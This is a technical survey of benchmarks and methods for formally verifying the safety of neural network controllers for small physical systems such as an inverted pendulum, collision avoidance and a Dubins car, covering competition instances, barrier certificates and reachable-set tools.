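# Benchmarks for Verifying the Safety of Learned Controllers: Inverted Pendulum, Collision Avoidance and Dubins Car

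## What a safety benchmark for a learned controller contains

A learned controller is a neural network that controls a physical system. It reads the system's current state, such as its angle and speed, and returns a torque, force or turn command. Engineers train the network by trial and error or by having it imitate an existing controller, rather than deriving a control law from the equations of motion. The network can perform well in every test and still fail from a starting state that nobody tried. Safety verification aims to rule out such failures by proof. A program called a verifier takes the equations of motion and the network's weights and tries to prove that the system never enters a forbidden state, whichever permitted state it starts from.

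Researchers develop and compare verifiers on benchmarks, which are problems with published equations, networks and requirements. Three small systems appear often: the inverted pendulum, a vehicle that must avoid a collision with another, and the Dubins car, which drives forward at constant speed and has a limited turning rate.

### The parts of an instance

A benchmark instance is one complete problem, made up of a plant, a controller network, a rule for connecting the two, a specification and a time limit.

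The plant is the physical system, given by its equations of motion. Its state x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, its input u is the quantity the controller sets, and a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes. A good example comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an instance called Single Pendulum: a ball of mass m on a massless rod of length L, with a motor that applies a torque T at the pivot. If θ is the angle from the upright position, g gravity and c friction, then

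θ̈ = (g/L) sin θ + (T − c θ̇)/(mL²).

With the competition's values (m = L = 0.5, g = 1, c = 0), this becomes θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T. The table lists the rest of the instance. The layer sizes come from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which uses the same problem.

| Part | Single Pendulum |
|---|---|
| State and input | angle θ and angular velocity θ̇; torque T |
| Controller network | two hidden layers of 25 ReLU units, trained by imitation |
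| Connection | a new torque every 0.05 seconds, constant in between |
| Initial set | θ from 1.0 to 1.175, θ̇ from 0 to 0.2 |
| Requirement | θ between 0 and 1 at all times from 0.5 to 1 second |
| Disturbance | none |

Each layer of a controller network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to every entry. The most common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; sigmoid and tanh are smooth S-shaped alternatives. The verifier treats the weights as fixed, so a proof covers one particular network and no longer applies if that network is retrained. In the 2019 competition, the tool Verisig could not handle ReLU, so its developers retrained the controllers with tanh units. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) notes that Verisig's results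 therefore differ slightly from those of the other tools.

How a network was trained is not part of the statement to be proved, but it can greatly affect how hard the proof is. The 2026 suite has a navigation task with two controllers of identical architecture, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to handle uncertainty in the state. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

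The specification is the full statement to be proved. Most instances in the competition are what Abate, Althoff and colleagues call safety problems in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. Given a set of initial states and a set of unsafe states, the task is to check that the state stays outside the unsafe set at all times. A specification also fixes the time span and any disturbance, which is an unknown influence of bounded size. The proof must hold for every disturbance within the bound. Akinwande and colleagues write all this as a tuple of eleven entries, in which the unsafe set may change from one time step to the next. The pendulum benchmark uses a changing unsafe set because some of its initial angles are already above 1. The set is empty for the first half second, while the controller brings the rod into the allowed range.

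The tuple doesn't include a time limit because the limit applies to the verifier, not the pendulum, but it still affects results. The tool CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds to verify a quadrotor instance in 2026, so a half-hour limit would have stopped that run before it produced an answer.

### Closing the loop

The closed loop is the plant and its controller running together, each taking the other's output as its input. Papers call it a neural network control system, a neural feedback loop or a neural feedback system. ARCH-COMP instances typically use sample-and-hold, in which the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant until the next reading. Under continuous feedback, the control input follows the state at every instant. A third option replaces the plant's differential equation with a step-by-step rule. The competition uses forward Euler integration for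 this, x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k), u(k))·Δt, which moves the state along a straight line for each interval Δt.

In the Single Pendulum benchmark, whether the controller meets its specification depends on how the control loop is modelled in time. In 2026 three tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach) verified it under sample-and-hold, in 0.6 to 4.1 seconds. The fourth, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, under which the controller fails. Sasaki and colleagues show a simulation that starts at the upper corner of the initial set and does not get below the limit within half a second. Akinwande and colleagues used the Euler version with the same 0.05-second step and also report that the specification does not hold. No tool made an error. The results differ because the closed loops did, even though the weights and the sets were the same each time.

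### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verifier returns "verified" if it proves the specification, "falsified" if it finds a counterexample, and "unknown" if it does neither. A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" for a false specification.

The first two verdicts require very different amounts of evidence. A single unsafe run disproves safety, but proving safety requires covering every initial state and every admitted disturbance. Even a tiny initial set contains infinitely many states, and each simulation starts from only one of them, so a million safe simulations still leave the states in between untested. Simulations can't show that those states are safe without a bound on how much the behaviour can change from one tested state to the next, which the verifier must supply.

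In the double pendulum instances of 2026, verifying a controller took much longer than falsifying one. CROWN-Reach falsified one controller in 1.2 seconds with a run from a single starting state, in which all four state variables equal 1.3. To verify the other, it divided the initial set into 225 pieces and enclosed the motion from each, which took 67 seconds. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to falsify the first controller and almost 14 minutes to verify the second. The two controllers have somewhat different requirements, so the times are not directly comparable, but the imbalance is typical.

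Simulation can wrongly refute safety. A computer solves a differential equation approximately, so a run that barely touches the unsafe set may do so only because of rounding or integration error. Abate and colleagues point out that the exact states along a violating run would almost surely involve irrational numbers, so another program can rarely confirm the run as a true execution. To address this, when a random simulation violates the specification, CORA recomputes the run with guaranteed error bounds before reporting a falsification. JuliaReach likewise encloses its violating run in a validated set.

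A tool may return "unknown" because it ran out of time, which Abate and colleagues describe as the typical reason, or because its analysis is too imprecise, which is at least as important here. A reachability tool computes an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. If the enclosure misses the unsafe set, the system is safe. If the two overlap, the tool cannot determine whether the overlap contains reachable states or only slack in the enclosure, so an "unknown" verdict is not evidence that the controller is unsafe. On a spacecraft docking instance, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its enclosure grew rapidly and it returned "unknown" after 95 seconds. JuliaReach also failed on the full problem, but it proved the property once its developers halved the range of initial velocities.

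### Checking a network and checking a loop

Much of the research on neural network verification concerns open-loop properties, which require the network's outputs to lie in a permitted region for every input in a given region. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give an example from aircraft collision avoidance, that the network commands a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The property is sensible, but proving it does not show that the aircraft stay apart, which depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and what the network commands a second later. When Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop of network and aircraft, they found collisions, even though they assumed perfect sensors, an immediate response to every command and an intruder that flies straight.

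To check a closed loop over a fixed time span, the verifier repeats the same calculation at each control step. It encloses the network's possible outputs over the current set of states, encloses the plant's motion under those outputs, and uses the resulting set as the start of the next step. If the enclosures are loose, that set includes states the plant cannot reach, and the verifier carries them forward with the rest.

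Bounding the controller separately from the system can quickly make the computed range of states far too wide. Let the state be a number x, let the next state be x + u, and let the controller return u = −x/2, so that each step halves the state. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and adding the two ranges gives a next state between −3/2 and 3/2. This range contains every possible next state, but it has grown by half while the true range has shrunk by half, because the addition doesn't account for u being negative exactly when x is positive. After ten steps the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed one is about ±58, so a stable system appears to diverge.

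Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) warned in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that simply combining a tool for differential equations with a tool for networks leads to "severe overestimation errors". Modern verifiers track some of the dependence between state and input, but seldom all of it. The shape of the enclosure also adds overestimation. If a tool stores every set as an upright box and the true set rotates, the box must grow to cover the tilted corners, and grow again at the next step. The number of steps therefore matters as much as the size of the network. Single Pendulum has 20 control steps. The competition's CartPole instance, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has 500, and CORA's developers could verify it only after cutting each side of the initial set to 40 percent of its original length.

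Some questions about a closed loop reduce to a check on one network. A barrier certificate is a function whose zero level the system cannot cross towards the unsafe set. Verifying it means checking conditions at each state, without stepping through time. *VNN-COMP*, the competition for open-loop tools, uses this approach. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes nine control tasks that merge plant, controller and certificate into a single network.

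### Why the systems are small

Two to six state variables are few by engineering standards. Benchmarks are kept this small mainly to limit computation. A verifier that divides each state variable into ten intervals has 100 cells to examine for a pendulum with two state variables and a trillion for a quadrotor with twelve. Small systems also make the tools easier to check, since anyone can plot a two-dimensional enclosure next to some simulations and see whether it looks plausible. Industrial problems would be more convincing, but Abate and colleagues report that they are hard to obtain and tend to be either far too hard or too easy to distinguish between tools.

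Each of the three systems poses different difficulties for a verifier. The inverted pendulum has only two state variables, but its upright position is an unstable equilibrium. Without torque, any small deviation grows, and so does any overestimate in an enclosure of the reachable states. Collision avoidance adds a moving hazard and a controller that picks from a short list of commands. If an enclosure contains some states that lead to "climb" and others that lead to "descend", the verifier must follow both commands, and the number of branches can multiply at every step. In the Dubins car, the heading angle enters the equations through a sine and a cosine, which makes sets of states rotate and bend. The car's limited turning rate also means that a collision can become unavoidable well before the car touches anything.

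### From the 2019 proposal to a yearly competition

The workshop behind the competition, ARCH (2014), first met in Berlin in April 2014, aiming to build a curated set of benchmarks for systems with continuous dynamics. The competition began in 2017 and did not include neural networks at first. In 2019 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argued that work on closed loops with neural network controllers lacked a common set of examples. They proposed a set in which the plants have two to six state variables and the controllers have eleven to a few hundred neurons.

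ARCH-COMP opened a category for such systems the same year. Developers ran three tools on five problems, using their own machines, and all three tools produced results for only one problem, an adaptive cruise controller. Two of the tools failed on the cart-pole, and the third verified half a second of its motion. The eighth edition, in 2026, had four tools, twelve benchmarks and common hardware. Plants have grown to twelve state variables, but the networks have not grown as much. The 2019 and 2026 reports both note that no network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

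Even with this shared suite, each of the three names covers several problems with different definitions. The inverted pendulum in the 2019 proposal sits on a cart and has four state variables and linearised equations, whereas Single Pendulum has a fixed pivot, two state variables and a sine term in its equations. In the competition's collision avoidance problem, VerticalCAS, nine small networks produce advisories for a pilot to climb or descend. Bak and Tran study ACAS Xu, in which 45 larger networks produce advisories to turn left or right. The suite has no problem called Dubins car. The closest is Unicycle, but its controller can change the vehicle's speed. Bak and Tran give their aircraft Dubins dynamics with five possible turning rates, so their problem is both a collision avoidance problem and a Dubins car problem.

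## Initial, safe and unsafe sets, and the conditions to be proved

Two benchmarks with the same plant and controller can still pose different problems if they specify different initial, safe or unsafe sets. Researchers also define these sets slightly differently, so the meaning of "verified" depends on the definitions used.

### The sets and the horizon

The state domain D is the region in which the equations of motion and the conditions of a proof apply. The initial set I contains the states from which the system may start. The safe set S contains the states it may occupy, and the unsafe set U contains the states it must never enter. Some specifications add a goal set G, which the system must reach. The horizon T is the length of time the claim covers, which may be infinite. The table shows these parts for the navigation task of Sasaki and colleagues, in which a robot has to drive past an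 obstacle.

| Part | Navigation task |
|---|---|
| State domain D | no limits on position, heading or speed |
| Initial set I | both coordinates from 2.9 to 3.1; heading and speed zero |
| Unsafe set U | both coordinates from 1 to 2, at any heading and speed |
| Safe set S | every state outside U |
| Goal set G | both coordinates from −0.5 to 0.5, at any heading and speed |
| Horizon T | 6 seconds |

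In this task, the safe set is whatever remains after the obstacle is removed. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, start with the safe set instead. For a Dubins car that follows a straight line, they choose a box of acceptable distances and angles and treat the rest of the domain as unsafe. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, define a domain, an initial set and an unsafe set, but no safe set.

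The word "safe" also has a stricter meaning. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call a system safe with respect to a set if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. Such a set is invariant and serves as both the initial set and the safe set. Most benchmarks require only that trajectories from a small initial set stay in a much larger safe set, which need not be invariant.

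### Four kinds of claim

Avoidance over a finite time means that the state x(t) is outside U for every starting state in I and every time t from 0 to T. For example, TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside, and its four state variables must all stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. A proof of this does not show that the system stays within these bounds afterwards, because the state could be at the edge and moving outwards when the 20 seconds end.

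A reach-while-avoid claim adds a goal set G, which every trajectory must reach in finite time while staying out of U until then. The timing varies between instances. The competition's unicycle must reach its goal box within 10 seconds, whereas the navigation robot must be in its goal region at 6 seconds. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, warn that the claim covers a trajectory only until it arrives, so the trajectory may later leave the goal set and become unsafe. They define a separate property for systems that must also remain in a given final set after reaching the goal.

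Safety for all time means that no trajectory starting in the initial set ever enters the unsafe set. A tool that encloses the motion one step at a time usually cannot prove this, because it can check only finitely many steps. The standard proof is a barrier certificate.

If random noise acts on the plant, it may be impossible to guarantee avoidance, and the claim becomes a lower bound on its probability. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) defines the safety probability as the chance that the state stays in S for H time steps from the worst starting state in I. The bound uses a non-negative function B, scaled differently from the barrier certificates below. B is at most γ on the initial set and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and it rises by at most β per step on average while the state is in S. Suppose each run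 stops at its first unsafe state. After H steps, the average of B over all runs is at most γ + βH, and every run that stopped in U contributes at least 1. The probability of becoming unsafe is therefore at most γ + βH, and the safety probability is at least 1 − (γ + βH). With γ = 0.02 and β = 0.001, this lower bound is 93 percent over 50 steps and falls to zero at 980 steps.

Such a figure is a lower bound, not an estimate. On one vehicle model, an established polynomial method gave a bound of 0 percent or ran out of computing resources, while Mathiesen and colleagues obtained a bound of 87 percent with a neural network. The 0 percent meant only that the polynomial method had proved nothing, so the vehicle could still have avoided a crash.

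Probabilistic claims usually need a finite horizon, because noise with no maximum size will eventually push the state out of any bounded safe set. If the risk of leaving is at least 1 percent at every step, for example, the chance of staying in the set for k steps is at most 0.99 to the power k, which tends to zero. A reach-while-avoid claim can avoid this problem because the state only has to stay safe until it reaches the goal. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) prove such claims over an infinite horizon, with a chosen probability, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*.

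### Barrier certificates

Safety for all time would follow from any function B that is at most zero on every reachable state and positive on every unsafe state. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) takes this as the general principle behind barrier certificates. In general nobody can check it directly, because the reachable states are the very thing the verifier does not know. Researchers therefore use stronger conditions that involve only known sets. For a closed loop ẋ = f(x, k(x)) with controller k, Zhao and colleagues require a continuously differentiable function B with three properties:

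1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in I.
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in U.
3. Ḃ(x) < 0 for every x in D with B(x) = 0.

Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x, k(x)) is the rate at which B changes along the trajectory through x.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose a trajectory starts in I, stays in D and is in U at time t₁. Along this trajectory, B changes continuously from at most zero at the start to a positive value at t₁, so there is a last moment before t₁ at which B equals zero. Immediately after that moment B is positive, so its rate of change at that moment cannot be negative. This contradicts condition 3, so no such trajectory exists. The argument works for any t₁, so the result holds for all time.

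Peruffo and colleagues write condition 3 with ≤ instead of <. The weaker inequality is enough if the gradient of B is nonzero wherever B is zero. Ames and colleagues include that requirement when they state Nagumo's theorem, the 1940s result on which these conditions rest, and *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) includes it in its definition. Without it the proof can fail. Suppose ẋ = 1, the initial set runs from −1 to −0.5, the unsafe set runs from 0.5 to 1, and B = x³. B is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. It is zero only at x = 0, where Ḃ = 3x² = 0, so the condition with ≤ holds. Yet every trajectory from the initial set passes through zero and enters the unsafe set. The strict inequality excludes this case, because Ḃ cannot be negative where the gradient is zero.

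Certificate networks with ReLU units have kinks where the gradient does not exist. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore first states the conditions in terms of sets instead of derivatives. The region on the safe side of the certificate must contain I, must not intersect U and must be invariant. The paper then proves that invariance can be decided by checking a derivative condition separately on each linear piece of the network along the region's boundary.

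A failed search for a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe. Edwards and colleagues cite a theorem that certificates of the strict form exist for every safe system, but a tool may search a class of functions that does not contain one. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves a comparable result for continuous-time systems with noise. A polynomial certificate must exist if the true probability of leaving the safe set stays strictly below the permitted threshold across the initial set. The theorem also assumes that the noise acts in every direction and that the safe set has a smooth boundary.

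### A worked example

A simple example is a plant with one state variable x, dynamics ẋ = x + u, and an input u between −1 and 1. Without control, any deviation from zero grows, as it does for an upright pendulum. The controller is u = −2x, clipped to the permitted range. A network with two ReLU units computes it exactly, as u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1). The initial set is |x| ≤ 0.5, the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 1.5, the domain is the whole line, and the proposed certificate is B = x² − 0.81.

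The input is clipped when |x| > 0.5. For |x| ≤ 0.5, the closed loop is ẋ = −x. For x > 0.5, the input is −1 and ẋ = x − 1. For x < −0.5, the input is 1 and ẋ = x + 1.

1. On the initial set x² is at most 0.25, so B is at most −0.56.
2. On the unsafe set x² is at least 2.25, so B is at least 1.44.
3. B is zero at x = 0.9 and x = −0.9. At 0.9, ẋ = −0.1 and Ḃ = 2xẋ = −0.18. At −0.9, ẋ = 0.1 and Ḃ is again −0.18.

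All three conditions hold, so the system is safe for all time. The proof also shows that no trajectory starting in |x| ≤ 0.9 can leave that interval, which is more than the specification requires.

The certificate is not unique, since B = x² − c² works for every c from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1. The choice of c matters when there is a disturbance. If ẋ = x + u + w and w can be anything between −0.2 and 0.2, the state can move outwards at a rate of 0.1 at x = 0.9, so the original certificate fails. The system is still safe, and B = x² − 0.36 proves it, because at x = 0.6 the state moves inwards at a rate of at least 0.2 for every allowed w.

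Condition 3 evaluates the controller at the current state, so the proof assumes continuous feedback and does not cover a sample-and-hold loop. Suppose such a loop has a sampling interval of 1.5 seconds. From x = 0.5, the controller applies u = −1, which carries the state past zero to −1.24. It then switches to u = 1, but at −1.24 that input is too weak to reverse the motion, and the state reaches −1.5 about 0.7 seconds later.

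### Whether a safe input exists, and whether the controller chooses it

A control barrier function concerns what the plant permits, not what a particular controller does. In the same sign convention, it is a function B such that for every state with B(x) ≤ 0 there is an admissible input u with

∇B(x) · f(x, u) ≤ α(−B(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set B may rise, but on the boundary, where the right-hand side is zero, some input must stop it from rising. Most papers on the subject use h = −B, so that the set is h ≥ 0 and the condition reads ḣ ≥ −α(h). Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use this opposite sign. They also require the set to lie inside the safe set and, if the benchmark has an initial set, to contain it.

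The condition on a barrier certificate must hold when u is the controller's own output, k(x), while the condition on a control barrier function need only hold for some admissible u at each state. In the worked example, B = x² − 0.81 is also a control barrier function, since u = −1 for positive x and u = 1 for negative x keep B from rising anywhere in the set. If the controller always returned zero, B would still be a control barrier function, because that condition does not involve the controller, but the plant would follow ẋ = x and go from 0.5 to 1.5 in 1.1 seconds.

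Panja and Platzer (2026), in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, make the same distinction. They ask whether a safe input exists before anyone builds a controller, and treat the safety of a concrete controller as a separate problem. Ames and colleagues connect the two by proving that a controller keeps the set invariant if it varies smoothly enough and always picks an input that satisfies the condition. Because a given controller may not always pick such an input, they add a filter that replaces its output with the nearest input that satisfies the condition. The resulting proof covers the network together with the filter, but not the network alone, so a result is hard to interpret unless its authors state which of the two they verified.

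### Small unsafe sets and trajectories that leave the domain

A proof of avoidance covers only the states that the benchmark labels unsafe. In Sasaki and colleagues' attitude-control instance, which concerns a rotating rigid body, the unsafe set is a box in six variables with sides of 0.1 or 0.2, so a state is unsafe only if all six variables are in range at once. The tool CORA verified that the system avoids this box for 3 seconds, but a body that tumbled out of control elsewhere in the state space would also meet the specification. The proof would mean much more if the unsafe set were everything outside a region of acceptable behaviour.

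In discrete time, a trajectory can jump over a thin unsafe set. Suppose the unsafe set in the worked example were only the strip from 1.5 to 1.6. With u = 0 and forward Euler steps of half a second, the state goes from 0.5 to 0.75, 1.125 and 1.69. No step lands in the strip, so the discrete-time model is safe from this starting state, even though the continuous trajectory crosses the strip.

The domain can weaken a proof in a similar way. Peruffo and colleagues limit their guarantee to trajectories contained in D because nobody has checked condition 3 outside it, so a trajectory could leave D and re-enter it in the unsafe set. This is a practical concern for vehicles. In *VertexCBF* (2026), a Dubins car moves at speed 1 in a box of positions from −4 to 4, with a round obstacle at the centre. A car close to the edge and heading outwards cannot turn quickly enough to stay in the box.

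If the domain D is badly chosen, the conditions can hold without showing that the controller is safe. Suppose that in the worked example D contains only the states with |x| ≤ 1.3. The constant function B = −1 then meets all three conditions, because it is negative on the initial set, D contains no unsafe state, and B is never zero. This is true for every controller, including one that always returns u = 1 and drives the state from 0.5 to 1.5 in about 0.51 seconds. In the worked example, B = x² − 0.81 does prove safety on the same small domain, because a trajectory would have to cross the zero level at 0.9 before reaching the edge at 1.3. In general, the region where B ≤ 0 should be bounded and lie strictly inside D.

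Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing an unsafe set that covers the whole region between the safe box and the edge of the domain D, so the car cannot leave D without first entering the unsafe set. Mathiesen and colleagues stop any run that leaves the domain and count it as a failure.

### Trivial, feasible and impossible specifications

If the initial set in the worked example is enlarged to |x| ≤ 1.2, the certificate fails condition 1, since B(1.2) = 0.63. This failure alone does not rule out another certificate or controller, but none can succeed here because the actuator is too weak to keep a state that starts at x = 1.2 out of the unsafe set. Every admissible input is at least −1, so ẋ ≥ x − 1. The gap x − 1 starts at 0.2 and grows at least as fast as 0.2eᵗ, which gives x(t) ≥ 1 + 0.2eᵗ. This lower bound reaches 1.5 when eᵗ = 2.5, after about 0.92 seconds, so the state has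 entered the unsafe set by then under any controller.

A specification is feasible if at least one admissible controller satisfies it. For safety over all time, this means that I must lie inside a set that avoids U and that some admissible controller can keep invariant. The largest such set in the example is |x| ≤ 1, although the safe set extends to |x| ≤ 1.5. States between these bounds are safe at the moment, but no admissible controller can keep the system in the safe set from there. When no controller can keep the whole safe set invariant, the method in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) constructs a smaller subset that can be kept invariant. For larger systems, it is hard to tell how small this subset has to be. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls it "notoriously challenging" to verify that a function is a control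 barrier function, especially for nonlinear plants with tight input limits.

Feasibility also depends on the horizon. The table compares three controllers for the example. The first always pushes in the positive direction, the second does nothing, and the third is the clipped controller.

| Initial set | Horizon | u = 1 | u = 0 | u = −2x, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 s | safe | safe | safe |
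| −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 s | unsafe | safe | safe |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | unlimited | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| −1.2 to 1.2 | 0.5 s | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| −1.2 to 1.2 | 1 s | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

With the small initial set and a horizon of half a second, the specification is trivial because no admissible input can push the state to 1.5 in that time. With the large initial set and a horizon of one second, no controller can satisfy it. A "verified" verdict in the first case or a "falsified" verdict in the second therefore gives no information about the controller, and only the rows in between distinguish good controllers from bad ones.

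A missing goal can also make a task too easy. Panja and Platzer analyse a simple cruise control problem in which the following car sets its own speed, from zero upwards, and the car in front never reverses. A speed of zero always keeps the distance safe, so a controller that never moves the car would meet the safety condition but not a reach-while-avoid condition.

One verified controller is enough to show that a real benchmark's specification is feasible, but a falsified controller does not show that it is infeasible. In the competition's airplane instance, the three orientation angles start between 0 and 1 and must stay between −1 and 1, so some starting states are on the edge of the safe set. CORA falsified the supplied controller, but the benchmark states no limits on the forces and moments a controller may apply, so a better controller might still meet the specification.

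## How verification methods turn a benchmark into a proof

Verification methods fall into five families. Reachable-set tools enclose the system's motion step by step and check whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set. The other four check a certificate's conditions, using a logic solver, bounds over small cells, the linear pieces of a ReLU network, or polynomial algebra. Most of these methods need guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs.

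### A bound through two neurons

The worked example in the previous section has the plant ẋ = x + u and the controller u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1). If x is between 0 and 1, the true range of u is −1 to 0.

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for the result of every operation. The first neuron's output lies between 1 and 3 and the second's between 0 and 1, so u lies between 1 − 3 + 0 = −2 and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. This range is three times as wide as the true range because the calculation combines the first neuron's value at x = 1 with the second neuron's value at x = 0.

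Linear bound propagation keeps each bound as a linear function of x. The first neuron's input is always positive, so its output is exactly 2x + 1. The second neuron's input, z = 2x − 1, runs from −1 to 1, so the neuron can be on or off. Over that range ReLU(z) lies below the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points, and above the line αz for any α from 0 to 1. Substituting z = 2x − 1 gives

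−2x + α(2x − 1) ≤ u ≤ −x.

The upper bound is at most 0. The lower bound is smallest at x = 1, where it equals α − 2. Setting α = 1 makes this minimum −1, so the two bounds match the true range. With α = 0 the minimum is −2, no better than interval arithmetic. α-CROWN, a variant of the widely used CROWN algorithm for computing such bounds, optimises slopes such as α.

Keeping the linear bound after the last layer also gives a tighter bound on ẋ. Adding x to both sides of u ≤ −x gives ẋ ≤ 0 on the whole interval, while a tool that kept only the constant bound u ≤ 0 could prove only ẋ ≤ 1.

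In deeper networks, the order of calculation also affects how tight the bounds are. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) compares forward propagation with CROWN. Forward propagation relaxes each layer separately, and the errors accumulate. CROWN works backwards from the output and takes the later layers into account, which often gives much tighter bounds with moderate extra computation.

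### Computing reachable sets

A reachable-set tool takes as input the plant, the controller, the initial set, the unsafe set and a finite horizon. It produces a sequence of sets that together contain every state the closed loop can occupy up to the horizon. At each control step, it bounds the controller's output, encloses the plant's motion and starts the next step from the result.

How a tool represents sets determines how much of the dependence between state and input it keeps. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the first section's halving example, x lies between −1 and 1 and u = −x/2, and interval arithmetic gave x + u a range of ±3/2. If the tool writes x = ε and u = −ε/2 with the same coefficient ε, the sum is ε/2 and the range is ±1/2, which is exact. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic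 Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) keeps these shared coefficients through the whole loop, then extends the expressions from linear to polynomial. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) adds linear equations between the coefficients. For linear plants, its method can compute the reachable set exactly and test for avoidance with linear programs.

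A Taylor model is a polynomial in the initial state and time, plus an interval that contains the error. Taylor models work well for differential equations but poorly for neural networks, where linear ones give loose results and higher-order ones can take too much computation. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* therefore bounds the network with CROWN and requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. The result is again a linear polynomial plus an interval, so the plant calculation can continue with it.

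For the two-neuron controller, keeping the dependence of u on x gives a tighter bound on the next state. With a common slope, the controller's output for x between 0 and 1 is u = −x − 0.25 ± 0.25. If the controller holds its output for 0.1 seconds, the solution of ẋ = x + u is about 1.105x + 0.105u, which becomes x − 0.026 ± 0.026. This puts the next state between −0.053 and 1, compared with a true range of 0 to 1. Treating x and u as independent would give −0.105 to 1.105, and the next step would start from that wider set.

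The four tools in the 2026 competition, as Sasaki and colleagues describe them, combine these ingredients differently.

| Tool | Network | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | its own reachability algorithms for linear and nonlinear plants |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds from CROWN and α-CROWN | Taylor models, from the library Flow* |
| immrax | linear bounds from CROWN | intervals or polytopes, with continuous feedback |
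| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models |

Polynomial zonotopes allow products of coefficients, so the sets can be curved. immrax builds a larger system whose variables describe the enclosure, so one trajectory of the larger system bounds all trajectories of the original.

When the enclosure grows too large, verification tools usually split the initial set and analyse each piece separately. This helps partly because fewer neurons can switch between on and off within a smaller piece. For instance, splitting the interval from 0 to 1 at 0.5 fixes the state of both neurons on each half, which makes the linear bounds exact. JuliaReach split the initial set of TORA, the cart with a rotating weight, into 240 boxes to verify the ReLU controller. CROWN-Reach needed only 12 pieces for the same instance, but 1,024 for the quadrotor.

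The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of uncertain variables, and splitting may still not be enough. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor from the full initial set, although the controller appeared correct in simulations. It succeeded when the developers reduced each uncertain range to a hundredth of its width.

When the computed reachable set overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may come only from over-approximation, so tools refute a controller by searching directly for a run that violates the property. On most benchmarks, CORA first simulates random runs and tries to prove the property only if none of them violates it.

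A reachable-set proof normally covers only the time up to the horizon. It can be extended to all time if the closed loop follows the same rule at every step and the set at the end of one step lies inside the set at the start of an earlier step. All later motion then stays within the enclosures already computed between those two points. This containment isn't guaranteed, because overestimation in the computed sets can keep the later set from fitting inside the earlier one.

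### Training a certificate and querying a solver

A barrier certificate gives safety for all time, but somebody has to find one. The usual procedure trains a network as a candidate and then asks a solver whether the candidate is correct. It needs the plant, the domain and the initial and unsafe sets. The controller can be given in advance, or the procedure can train it together with the certificate, as Zhao and colleagues do:

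1. Sample states from the domain, the initial set and the unsafe set.
2. Train both networks with a loss that is positive wherever a sampled state violates one of the three barrier conditions.
3. Negate the conditions and ask the solver for a state that satisfies the negation.
4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. Otherwise, change the training and try again.

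The conditions concern individual states, so no simulation is necessary. The solver is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a logical combination of equations and inequalities has a solution. Zhao and colleagues use iSAT3, which rules out boxes of states by interval reasoning and splits the boxes that remain.

When the solver finds a state that violates a condition, a common scheme called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis adds that state to the training data and retrains. Zhao and colleagues instead retrain with a larger margin in the loss. For their Dubins car, a pair of networks trained with no margin on the three conditions failed verification. A fine-tuned pair passed after they changed the loss to require the certificate's derivative to be below −0.01 near the certificate's zero level.

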